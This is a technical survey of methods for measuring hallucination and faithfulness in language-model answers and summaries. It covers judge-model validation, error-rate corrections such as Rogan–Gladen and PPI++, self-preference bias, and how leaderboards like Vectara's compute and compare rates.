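Grok-4.3 comes first on precision and last on F1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the reverse. Santillana concludes that measuring precision alone rewards models for saying less. Claude's results support this, since its precision was seven points lower than Grok's but its recall was 38 points higher. Grok's rankings are weaker evidence, because it led GPT-5.5 on precision by only 0.001 and its F1 was only 0.009 below the next model's. On F1, Claude is well ahead of the other five models, which form a single group.

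The reordering was smaller in English. Claude had the highest precision (0.897) and the second-highest F1, while Grok had the second-highest precision and the highest F1, with a recall of 0.838. Grok made 8.9 claims per answer in English and 4.3 in Portuguese, so its low recall in Portuguese reflects how little it wrote in that language rather than a fixed trait of the model. The English comparison is flawed because a content filter blocked about a third of the questions for Grok and DeepSeek, so their scores rest on fewer questions than Claude's.

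The models may have left facts out because the standard prompt asked for an explanation from the data without asking for every fact or setting a length. Santillana therefore tried a prompt that told the models to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall in English fell from 0.60 to 0.47, which Santillana takes as evidence that prompting isn't the cause. But most of that fall came from Grok, whose recall dropped from 0.84 to 0.27. Without Grok, the mean would have fallen only from about 0.55 to 0.52. Two of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, improved by about ten points each. It is odd for a model to cover a third as much when asked to cover everything. Santillana mentions that failed calls to the claim extractor had at one stage counted as zero and reversed a ranking, before a new run corrected it. An evaluator who sees such a large drop should read some of the answers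 before trusting the score.

Santillana also tested a revision method in which a program checks a draft against the data and lists which claims to correct and which facts to add. The model then revises its answer over a few rounds. This raised the precision of GPT-5.4 mini from 0.640 to 0.881. The starting figure is lower than the model's score elsewhere in the study because this test used a stricter, rule-based extractor for scoring. The method works only where the program has all the relevant facts, in which case it could write a plain version of the answer itself.

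Small models trained on such plain versions reached an F1 of 0.98, well above every large model. They had learned to reproduce templates that state exactly the facts on the list. A fixed list of key facts is therefore easy to train for, which is a good reason to keep test lists out of the training material.

Some of the study's limits affect how far its results generalise. Santillana worked alone, and no human judge checked the scores, which correlated at only 0.55 with a judge model's ratings. The extractor recognises a fixed set of claim types, so it missed an invented remark about a title fight, and the answer containing it received full marks. The list of facts is complete only in that it includes everything the rules could derive. A fan who asks why a driver stopped on lap 12 may not care where he finished, yet an answer that omits the finishing position loses recall. The second set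 of tests, on weather forecasts, showed the same pattern in another narrow field. In Portuguese, Grok again had the highest precision (0.975), with a recall of 0.503, while GPT-5.4 mini had a precision of 0.947 and a recall of 0.667.

The models' failures also depended on the task. When recapping a whole race, they tended to include too much that could not be confirmed from the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.49 for precision and 0.42 for recall. Measuring precision alone would reveal the unsupported claims, but not the omissions in the shorter explanations.

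### Asking people whether a summary is concise

Before key facts became common, researchers usually asked people to judge conciseness directly. *SEAHORSE* (2023) is the largest collection of such judgements, with 96,645 summaries in six languages. Trained raters answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether it captured the article's main ideas and whether it represented the article's information concisely. They rated 43 per cent of the human-written summaries as concise. For the models, the share ranged from 10 per cent for a small, barely trained model to 56 per cent for the best one, a fine-tuned version of PaLM.

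The low conciseness scores are due to the rating instructions, not to wordiness. Most of the summaries were only one or two sentences long, and the human ones had a median length of 227 characters. Under these instructions, a summary cannot be a concise representation of an article if it contains information from elsewhere or misses the main ideas. In over 99 per cent of the cases where raters found one of those faults, they also answered no to conciseness. Reply B is six words long, but it would fail under this rule because of its omissions.

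The rating therefore combines faithfulness, completeness and economy, and a "no" doesn't show which one was at fault. For the best model, 31 per cent of summaries were not rated fully supported by the article, and 44 per cent were not rated concise. Wordiness alone can explain at most about 13 of those 44 points. Raters also found the question difficult, with pairs agreeing 72 per cent of the time and an alpha of only 0.41. A metric trained on these labels would learn the same mixture. Separate questions about faithfulness, completeness and economy would give clearer labels.

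### Filler and length

Key-fact matching detects filler through the conciseness score. Across the 28 models Zhou and colleagues tested, between 14 and 30 per cent of sentences conveyed no key fact. Conciseness was lowest for meetings, falling to 48.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 nano and 63.6 per cent for GPT-5, which wrote the most complete meeting summaries. Some of the unmatched sentences surely carried true and useful details that weren't on the key-fact list. An evaluator has to read a sample of them to estimate how many were padding.

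Different forms of filler need different treatment. BEGIN labels generic replies such as "That's an interesting question!" separately, but a judge prompt may count them as faithful. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (Ali, Zoabi and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for reducing hallucination on FaithDial conversations, using a prompt that expressly allowed "pure conversational filler with no factual content". Allowing filler is fair to a reply that opens with a friendly phrase and then answers the question, but a model that sent only friendly phrases would get a perfect score. The FACTS benchmark also rejects evasive answers for this reason.

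An off-topic addition, such as telling the user with the book about the children's room, is worse than a greeting. Because the source supports it, it passes a faithfulness check and may even raise the score, but the user has to read it to find out that it doesn't matter. Padding a reply with supported facts can also obscure an unsupported claim in an average. If Reply C also mentioned the children's room, the repairs and the reopening date, its claim precision would rise from 2/3 to 5/6, even though "emptied daily" would still be unsupported. Counting unsupported claims per response, as well as their share, guards against this.

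A model can also hallucinate less by saying less, so a claimed reduction in hallucination needs a check on how much the model says. Ali and colleagues checked this for image captions written by the model Gemma 3. Their method cut the share of captions that mentioned an object missing from the picture from 35.7 to 26.1 per cent. The average caption became only 2 per cent shorter but named 13 per cent fewer objects, down from 8.21 to 7.11. Ali and colleagues consider this drop small beside the improvement, but the share of named objects that were false fell only from 8.0 to 7.3 per cent. Together, these figures imply about 0.66 false objects per caption before and 0.52 after. Naming fewer objects at the old error rate would have lowered the figure to 0.57, so more than half of this reduction came from mentioning less. On FaithDial, by contrast, the edited model's replies came closer to the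 human-written ones, so they had probably not just become emptier.

Judge models can err in the other direction. When a prompt asks for one overall rating, a judge may rate the longer of two equally good responses higher because it looks more thorough, which is called length bias. A simple test is to add two sentences of pleasantries or repetition to responses the judge has already rated, then have it rate them again. If the ratings rise, the judge is rewarding padding. Matching key facts one by one reduces the problem, since extra words count only if they convey a fact on the list. Longer responses still have an advantage because they have more room for key facts. Reporting the average word count beside completeness lets readers see how much of a model's lead comes from length.

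In dialogue, an evaluator should not aim for a conciseness of 100 per cent, because some useful sentences convey no key fact. If a user writes that a book belonged to a relative who has just died, the reply should offer a word of sympathy before giving the new due date. If the user hasn't said when a book is due, a clarifying question can be the best reply. *Measuring Argument Salience* sorts sentences into argument, editorial and structural ones, and annotators can use a similar scheme for conversation. They can mark each sentence as conveying a key fact, helping the exchange along, or doing neither, and count only the last kind as filler. The instructions should specify how much social talk is welcome, for example one short sentence in reply to something the user said. "Great question!" would then be filler in Reply C, because the user had only asked what to do about a book.

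The formulas also need an exception for requests that the model can't answer from the source. If the user asks whether the library café is open, the notice contains no key facts, and completeness becomes zero divided by zero. The right reply, "The notice doesn't mention the café", matches no key facts, so it would score zero for conciseness. Evaluators should exclude these requests from both averages and score them only on whether the model declined to answer.

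## Checking whether a metric can be trusted

Claim checkers, key-fact matching and judge models all make mistakes that affect the scores. A checker can do well on one dataset and badly on another, as the FaithDial critic did, so a good published result is only a partial safeguard. Before relying on a checker, an evaluator should compare its verdicts with hand labels on responses from the models being evaluated, using the same documents as the evaluation.

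### Comparing the checker with hand labels

The comparison takes four steps:

1. Sample responses from every model and every kind of source in the evaluation, and set them aside. Nobody should use them to write the judge's prompt or choose a threshold.
2. Have trained annotators label them without seeing the checker's verdicts or the names of the models.
3. Run the checker on the same responses. Count the unsupported responses it flags and passes, then the faithful ones it flags and passes.
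4. Repeat the count separately for each model or condition that the evaluation compares.

Hiding the judge's verdicts avoids the inflated agreement that was likely in EVA-Bench, where the linguists could see the judge's analyses. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, acknowledges the same weakness in its labelling form, which showed the judge's verdict.

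The last step catches mistakes that are more common in one condition than another, as they were with the judge that exaggerated the effect of false sources. An overall rate can hide such mistakes. In the catalogue study, the judge made 24 mistakes, but eight were in one direction and 16 in the other, so they largely cancelled out and the rate was only four points off.

The sample must contain enough unsupported responses, which are usually rarer than supported ones. If a checker catches 35 of 50 unsupported responses, or 70 per cent, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. If one response in five is unsupported, finding 50 requires labelling about 250 responses per model.

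Evaluators can save effort by labelling a larger share of the flagged replies than of the passed ones, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 replies as unsupported. Annotators label 100 flagged replies and 100 passed ones, and find 40 unsupported replies in the first group and five in the second. Each labelled reply represents three flagged replies or seven passed ones, so the judge caught an estimated 120 unsupported replies and missed 35, a detection rate of 77 per cent. Without weighting, the estimate would be 40 of 45, or 89 per cent.

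### Accuracy when most responses are faithful

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. If 95 per cent of responses are faithful, a checker that passes everything is 95 per cent accurate and useless. Other measures keep the two kinds of response apart:

Sensitivity = unsupported responses flagged ÷ all unsupported responses

Specificity = faithful responses passed ÷ all faithful responses

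False-alarm rate = 1 − specificity

Macro-F1 gives each class its own F1 score and averages the two. For the unsupported class,

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

The formula for the faithful class is the same with the roles reversed. Some papers treat a correct response as the "positive" case, which swaps the meanings of sensitivity and specificity, so readers should check which convention a paper follows.

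Cheng and colleagues compared judge models with human ratings on 320 responses for FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of long answers about supplied documents. The published percentages imply that people rated about 252 responses as grounded, meaning fully supported, and 68 as not grounded. The table gives counts for some of the judges, calculated from the published percentages. The "new" prompt is a slightly modified version of the "old" one.

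| Judge | Caught, of 68 unsupported | Wrongly flagged, of 252 grounded | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6 | 65.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, old prompt | 23 | 19 | 80.0 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5, old prompt | 19 | 18 | 79.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9 | 56.9 |
| Passing every response | 0 | 0 | 78.8 | 44.1 |

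The most accurate judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, missed 58 of the 68 unsupported responses. GPT-5 with the new prompt caught the most unsupported responses, but it was less accurate overall than simply marking every response as supported. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose judges by macro-F1 and use the top two.

Macro-F1 also hides differences between judges. The two chosen judges have nearly the same score, but GPT-5 caught 13 more unsupported responses and raised 27 more false alarms. Its sensitivity is 67.6 per cent and its specificity 72.6 per cent, compared with 48.5 and 83.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone screening medical leaflets might prefer GPT-5, even though only 46 of its 115 flags were right. Evaluators should report both rates so that readers can choose.

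A small change to the prompt had a large effect on these rates. It raised the number of unsupported responses caught from 19 to 46 with GPT-5, but lowered it from 23 to 7 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Validation therefore applies only to a particular model with a particular prompt, and the judge must be tested again if either changes. The chosen judges may also do slightly worse on new responses, since Cheng and colleagues picked them from 13 combinations using the same 320 responses.

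Completeness judges need the same test. On the FACTS image questions, the judge flagged 82.6 per cent of the responses that people said were missing too many essential facts, but about a third of its flags were wrong.

### Metrics that flag everything

Most of the FACTS responses were grounded, but in some older dialogue datasets most replies are hallucinated, so a checker can score well by flagging every reply. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that several metrics did this. It tested six kinds of metric on four datasets, using responses from 37 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

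Of the datasets, only BEGIN and HaluEval came with labels for the responses, so only these can be used to check whether the metrics agree with people. The figures below are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 of the two classes in proportion to their size. UniEval is a pretrained evaluator, used here to score consistency. The ensemble combines the other five metrics. The judge that the paper calls GPT-4 was GPT-4o mini.

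| Dataset | GPT-4 judge | Ensemble | FaithDial critic | Knowledge-BERTScore | Q² | UniEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| BEGIN, TopicalChat | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
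| Average | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

UniEval has a weighted F1 of 0.75 on CMU-DoG, but it flagged 2,949 of the 2,950 replies as hallucinated. About 83 per cent of them were, so flagging every reply would be 83 per cent accurate and also have a weighted F1 of 0.75. Its macro-F1 would be only 0.45, because its F1 for faithful replies is zero. On TopicalChat, flagging every reply gives a weighted F1 of 0.74, higher than the GPT-4 judge's 0.71.

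Kulkarni and colleagues call this success a mirage and attribute it to metrics that capture hallucination poorly, but their choice of thresholds probably contributed too. For metrics that give a continuous score, they chose the threshold with the highest weighted F1. When a metric separates the classes poorly on skewed data, that threshold flags nearly everything. Their own ensemble, which they describe as promising, also flagged all but one reply on both CMU-DoG and TopicalChat.

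The metrics correlated weakly with one another, so the choice of metric can change the conclusion. On BEGIN, UniEval's scores tended to fall as the GPT-4 judge's rose. When Kulkarni and colleagues tested whether larger models hallucinate less, only the GPT-4 judge's scores showed a consistent effect of size. Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on Knowledge-BERTScore and better ones from the critic and the GPT-4 judge. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, so we can't tell which metric was right. The GPT-4 judge is the best guess because it agreed with people on the labelled datasets, but that agreement averaged 0.74, so it can still make many errors.

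### Paraphrases and long sources

A single error rate can also hide a checker's reliance on copied wording. Dziri and colleagues divided the BEGIN replies into three groups by the average length of the passages copied from the source. Every word-overlap and similarity metric they tested, as well as Q², gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that copied heavily than to supported replies that paraphrased. Among the paraphrased replies, only Q² still clearly separated supported from unsupported ones.

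Classifiers trained on standard entailment data to sort replies into BEGIN's three classes had macro-F1 scores of about 35 per cent. Training on a much smaller set of 8,000 examples raised the best classifier's score to 46 per cent. This set included replies made unsupported by swapping the subject and object of a sentence or replacing names. By comparison, individual annotators' labels had a precision of 96 per cent against the majority vote.

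All the metrics scored replies from CMU-DoG and TopicalChat lower than replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, and they gave supported and unsupported replies in the first two datasets nearly the same scores. Sources average 215 words in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, compared with 27 in Wizard of Wikipedia. Source length is a plausible reason, although the datasets also differ in topic and style.

Evaluators should include both faithful paraphrases and unsupported replies that borrow the source's wording in their labelled sample, and calculate the metric's error rate on each. This matters most when comparing a model that quotes with one that rewrites. If the metric tends to mark faithful paraphrases as unsupported, the model that rewrites will look less faithful even if both models make equally few errors.

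### Difficult summaries

Bao and colleagues tested 12 detectors on the 2024 version of FaithBench, and none did much better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), at 57.7 per cent. A version of MiniCheck had the highest macro-F1, at 54.9 per cent.

The sampling explains much of this. To find contested summaries, Bao and colleagues ran five popular detectors and kept a passage only if the detectors disagreed on at least seven of its ten summaries. When five detectors split three to two, either three or two of them are right, so their average accuracy on that summary can only be 60 or 40 per cent. Results near 50 per cent for these five detectors are therefore largely a product of the selection. Detectors not used in the selection, including MiniCheck and GPT-4 Turbo, also scored poorly, which suggests that the summaries are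 hard in themselves. The scores are a poor estimate of how often any detector fails on ordinary summaries, and Bao and colleagues warn against reading their rankings that way.

GPT-4 Turbo's macro-F1 was only 43.6 per cent, well below its balanced accuracy. About two thirds of the summaries counted as hallucinated. On such a dataset, a detector that caught a fifth of the hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others would have a balanced accuracy of about 58 per cent and a macro-F1 of about 43 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo probably labelled nearly every summary as free of hallucination, the opposite of UniEval's behaviour on BEGIN.

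### Conversations of several turns

*K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a test for multi-turn dialogue from Korean financial documents. Each item gives a detector the conversation so far, the user's question, a set of retrieved passages and the assistant's reply. Half of the 808 replies are faithful. For the other half, the researchers had GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly alter a faithful reply, replaced a reply with a refusal, or removed the evidence a reply depended on.

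Gemini 2.5 Flash detected hallucinated replies best, with an F1 of 0.860, ahead of GPT-5 at 0.823 and GPT-4o at 0.733. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 95.8 per cent of the hallucinated replies, but only 52 per cent of the replies it flagged were hallucinated, little better than if it had flagged every reply.

These figures depend on the even mix of hallucinated and faithful replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 83.9 per cent of the hallucinated replies and wrongly flagged about 11 per cent of the faithful ones. If only 50 of 1,000 replies were hallucinated, it would catch 42 and wrongly flag about 106, so fewer than three in ten of its flags would be correct. Such a mix is realistic for some errors. When Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 808 replies, a judge model found contradictions, unsupported additions or irrelevant answers in only 35. Wrongful refusals were much more common,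 at 189, nearly all from GPT-4o.

Refusals were the hardest replies for the detectors to classify. When asked to classify replies in more detail, GPT-5 correctly identified 90.4 per cent of the refusals that were wrong because the passages contained the answer, but only 34.6 per cent of those that were right because the answer was missing. An evaluator who relied on it would often penalise a model for correctly refusing to answer.

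Sensitivity also depended on which model had written the error. GPT-5 caught 82 per cent of the irrelevant answers written by GPT-4o, but only 41 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o tended to drift off the topic, while Gemini gave a neighbouring fact from the same document, such as the date a rule took effect when the user had asked when monitoring would begin. There were only about 40 such answers from each model, but every capable detector caught fewer of Gemini's. If two assistants differ in this way, the one with subtler errors will look more faithful than it is.

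Cho and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter detector, which had the highest accuracy on the detailed classification, at 89.6 per cent. Its training and test examples came from the same procedure, so it may partly have learned to recognise altered replies, as the FaithDial critic could recognise its editors' style.

### Correcting a flagged rate

Once the error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect from an overall score. The method comes from medical screening, where Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models. Let T be the true share of unsupported responses, F the share the judge flags, S its sensitivity and A its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share S of the unsupported responses and a share A of the rest:

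F = S × T + A × (1 − T)

Subtracting A from both sides gives F − A = T × (S − A), and therefore

T = (F − A) ÷ (S − A)

The true rate of unsupported responses is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. The formula requires the judge to flag unsupported responses more often than faithful ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly.

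For the GPT-5 judge in the FACTS test, S is 46/68 = 0.676 and A is 69/252 = 0.274. Suppose it flags 30 per cent of one assistant's responses and 40 per cent of another's:

T = (0.300 − 0.274) ÷ (0.676 − 0.274) = 0.065

T = (0.400 − 0.274) ÷ (0.676 − 0.274) = 0.31

The first assistant's true rate of unsupported responses is about 6.5 per cent, and the second's is about 31 per cent. The second's true rate is nearly five times as high, although its raw figure is only a third higher. Most of the first assistant's flags are false alarms, because the judge wrongly flags 27 per cent of supported responses.

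#### Uncertainty in the corrected rate

These results are less precise than they look, because S and A are themselves estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

[F(1 − F)/n + T² × S(1 − S)/u + (1 − T)² × A(1 − A)/f] ÷ (S − A)²

where n is the number of responses the judge scored, and u and f are the numbers of unsupported and faithful responses that people labelled. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only with more hand labels. Dividing by (S − A)² magnifies all three when the judge is weak.

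With a very large n and the FACTS counts, u = 68 and f = 252, their method gives these 95 per cent intervals:

| Flagged rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.5% | 0–19% |
| 40% | 31% | 19–45% |

With only 68 unsupported cases, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56 to 78 per cent. This matters most for the second assistant, which has the higher rate. The uncertainty in sensitivity alone means its corrected rate could be anywhere from 44 per cent, at the lowest sensitivity, to 25 per cent, at the highest. For the first assistant, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If that were 30 per cent instead of 27.4, the first assistant's corrected rate would be zero.

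The method fails with very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labelled examples of items that weren't in it, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. A negative rate means that the measured error rates are too imprecise or don't apply to these responses.

### When error rates differ between models

The correction used the same S and A for both assistants. If those values do apply to both, the second assistant is clearly worse, even though the two intervals meet at 19 per cent, because any error in S or A shifts both estimates in the same direction. But suppose the second assistant paraphrases more and the judge wrongly flags 38 per cent of its faithful responses. Its true rate would then be (0.40 − 0.38) ÷ (0.676 − 0.38), or about 7 per cent, practically the same as the first assistant's.

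Researchers often have to assume that a metric's error rates on labelled examples also hold for other kinds of examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs, none of which were pairs of comments by two human reviewers, but applied the rates to such pairs as well. The paper calls this assumption plausible but untested.

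Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can fail. Two judges marked the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to biology exam questions. The questions have known answers, so Fiedler could compare the judges' results with the truth. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
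|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Gemma was the better model, but both judges scored it below Qwen, and the shared correction made this apparent deficit roughly two to three times as large. The 95 per cent intervals for the shared correction lay entirely below zero, so a researcher would have confidently reported the wrong winner. This happened because both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is zero for a judge that guesses. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. J equals S − A, the denominator of the correction, so a low value magnifies any mismatch.

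Measuring error rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but left intervals more than 90 points wide. PPI++ did better. It starts from the hand-labelled rate for the model in question and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (flagged rate on all responses − flagged rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose people find 8 per cent of 250 labelled replies unsupported, and the judge flags 28 per cent of those replies and 30 per cent of all 5,000. For a judge about as good as GPT-5 in the FACTS test, the weight λ would be roughly 0.15, giving an estimate of 8.3 per cent. A weak judge has little influence on the result, so the estimate can't vary as much as the corrected rates did. In Fiedler's biology test, this method identified the better model but overstated the gap.

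Lee and colleagues favour the Rogan–Gladen correction because it still works when the labelled set contains a larger share of errors than the test set, as happens when an evaluator seeks out errors to label. Methods like PPI++ can be biased in that case. But PPI++ is the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of each model's responses, which a comparison between models needs anyway.

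Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and the difference between models. A clear difference rules out shared error rates, but sharing them can be unsafe even without one. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind.

### Self-preference

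Error rates may also differ because of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses and sometimes those of related models. Early studies found a good deal of self-preference, but a judge may also choose its own response because that response is better, or because the judge cannot tell which is better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's and measured how likely the judge was to prefer its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with a similarly poor one from another model and measured how likely the judge was to prefer that. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

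When judging answers on a reading comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own inferior answers 30.0 per cent of the time, but it favoured other models' inferior answers 6.5 points more often, so the 30.0 per cent does not show a bias towards its own answers. Gemma-2-9B, judging answers to general requests, favoured its own inferior answers 43.5 per cent of the time, 22.9 points more often than other models'. In reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results remained statistically significant. Some judges therefore do prefer their own answers, but much of what earlier researchers measured was the judges' uncertainty on hard questions.

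These experiments asked judges to choose between two answers. In faithfulness work a judge usually marks one response at a time, so the equivalent test is whether it misses more errors, or raises fewer false alarms, in responses from its own family. The bias can favour the judge's own family or count against it. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 marked Gemma 3 too low and Qwen too high. The judge in the catalogue study was also slightly stricter on models from its own vendor, though on only 14 items.

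The most common remedy for judges favouring their own model family is to use several judges from different companies, which is why Cheng and colleagues use two. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If a Gemini judge and a GPT judge each passed their own family's responses four percentage points too often, the average would still give both families a two-point advantage over Claude or Grok. Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own family avoids this, but then different judges mark different models, and a strict judge could distort the ranking. Publishing each judge's scores separately is better, because readers can then see whether the ranking changes with the judge.

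Evaluators should also remove anything that identifies a response's author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels attributing a response to the judge or to another model can bias the verdict in both directions. Removing names may not be enough, since *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that judges still favour their own responses when authorship is hidden. Paraphrasing every response would also disguise its style, but it could introduce or remove errors that the judge is supposed to find.

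Fresh human labels are the most reliable remedy, because they measure the judge's error rates on each model whatever the cause. Evaluators who add a new model to a comparison should label a sample of its responses by hand before applying the old error rates. A judge tested on older models may miss a newer model's subtler errors, and the newer model would then score better than the older ones even if it made as many errors.

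## Comparing models and reading published scores

Two competent teams can test the same models with the same checker and still rank them differently because they count different units, treat refusals differently, or choose sources of different difficulty. Readers need to know these choices to interpret a published percentage.

### Choices that change a ranking

A per-claim rate is the share of all claims that the source does not support. A per-response rate is the share of responses that contain at least one such claim. If every claim has the same probability p of being unsupported, independently of the others, a response with n claims contains at least one error with probability

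1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of claims are wrong and errors occur independently, about 18 per cent of ten-claim responses contain at least one error. The true figure is usually somewhat lower because errors cluster. A model that misreads one sentence of the source may draw three false claims from it in the same response.

The two rates can rank models in opposite orders, as with these two invented ones.

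| | Claims per response | Unsupported claims | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terse model | 5 | 3% | 14% |
| Detailed model | 12 | 2% | 22% |

A hospital that has to send back any note with a mistake in it would care about the last column. Someone who looks up single facts in long answers would care more about the column before it. Once a checker has gone through the claims, publishing both rates and the average number of claims takes almost no extra work.

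Refusals can also distort comparisons. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 articles. The first summarises all of them and hallucinates in 60 summaries, a rate of 6 per cent. The second refuses the 100 hardest articles and hallucinates in 45 of the other 900 summaries, a rate of 5 per cent. The second looks better if refusals are left out, but if they count as failures, it fails on 14.5 per cent of the articles. Both figures are correct, but the fairest comparison of faithfulness uses only the articles that both models summarised and reports refusals separately.

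Chance matters more than most rankings admit. For a rate p measured on n responses, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When two models have answered the same requests, though, an evaluator can do better by comparing them request by request. Say that on 1,000 requests only model A fails 50, only model B fails 30, and both fail another 40. Their error rates are 9 and 7 per cent. Treated as two separate samples, the difference of 2 points has an interval from −0.4 to 4.4, so it could easily be luck. The paired calculation ignores the requests on which the models agree:

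standard error = √(50 + 30 − (50 − 30)²/1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.9 points

This gives an interval from 0.3 to 3.7, and B is probably the better model. The data are the same in both calculations.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for building assistants on retrieved documents, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries since 2023. In November 2025 it replaced the dataset behind the ranking. Each model now receives one article at a time and is told to summarise it using only what the article contains, to infer nothing, and to write no more than 20 per cent of the article's length. A model that can't do this must reply with a fixed refusal. Vectara's own detector, HHEM (the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model), then scores each summary between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, so the published figure is a rate per response.

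The old articles were short, with a median of 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, according to Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara. By August 2025, the leading models on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* had hallucination rates of 0.6 to 0.8 per cent. On about 1,000 articles, that is the difference between six bad summaries and eight, which is too small to show which model is better.

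The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, drawn from ten fields including law, medicine and sport. Vectara classes roughly half of them as high-complexity, such as a manual explaining which pins set a chip's boot mode. Hallucination rates rose sharply on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6 per cent and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10 per cent.

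Scores from the two boards aren't comparable, because the articles changed, the prompt changed slightly, and the detector seems to have changed too, from an openly available version of HHEM to the commercial one. The difference in scores therefore doesn't mean that models got worse in the autumn of 2025.

The length limit also affects how to read the new rates. Vectara found that longer articles led to more hallucinated summaries. Long texts may be harder to summarise, but their summaries can also contain many more claims. A limit of 20 per cent allows 80 words for a 400-word article and 2,000 words for a 10,000-word one. Since one unsupported claim is enough for a summary to count as hallucinated, the per-response rate would rise with length even if the error rate per claim stayed the same.

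The same goes for differences between models. By the formula above, if Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the same error rate per claim, Gemini 3 Pro would have to write about 4.4 times as many claims to produce the gap between its 13.6 per cent and Flash-Lite's 3.3 per cent. That is a large difference under a shared limit, so wordiness probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. The board lists each model's average summary length, which readers should check before drawing conclusions from the rank.

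Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and publishes each model's answer rate, the share of articles it summarised. Its chart of the top 25 includes only models with an answer rate of at least 95 per cent. This threshold is sensible, but a model may still skip one article in twenty. When the best hallucination rates are around 3 per cent, skipping the articles it would have hallucinated on could improve a model's rank considerably. The old leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer as a refusal, but the refusal sentence that the new prompt prescribes, "I am unable to summarize this text", has seven. Anyone who combined the old rule with the new prompt would therefore send refusals to the detector as if they were summaries.

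#### How far to trust the detector

Tamber and colleagues tested the open version of HHEM on whole summaries from four human-labelled datasets. Its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8 per cent, ranging from 76.6 per cent on summaries by older systems to 52.6 per cent, barely above guessing, on FaithBench. HHEM was one of the detectors used to pick out difficult articles for FaithBench. The commercial version may well be better, but Vectara gave no error rates for it when announcing the new board.

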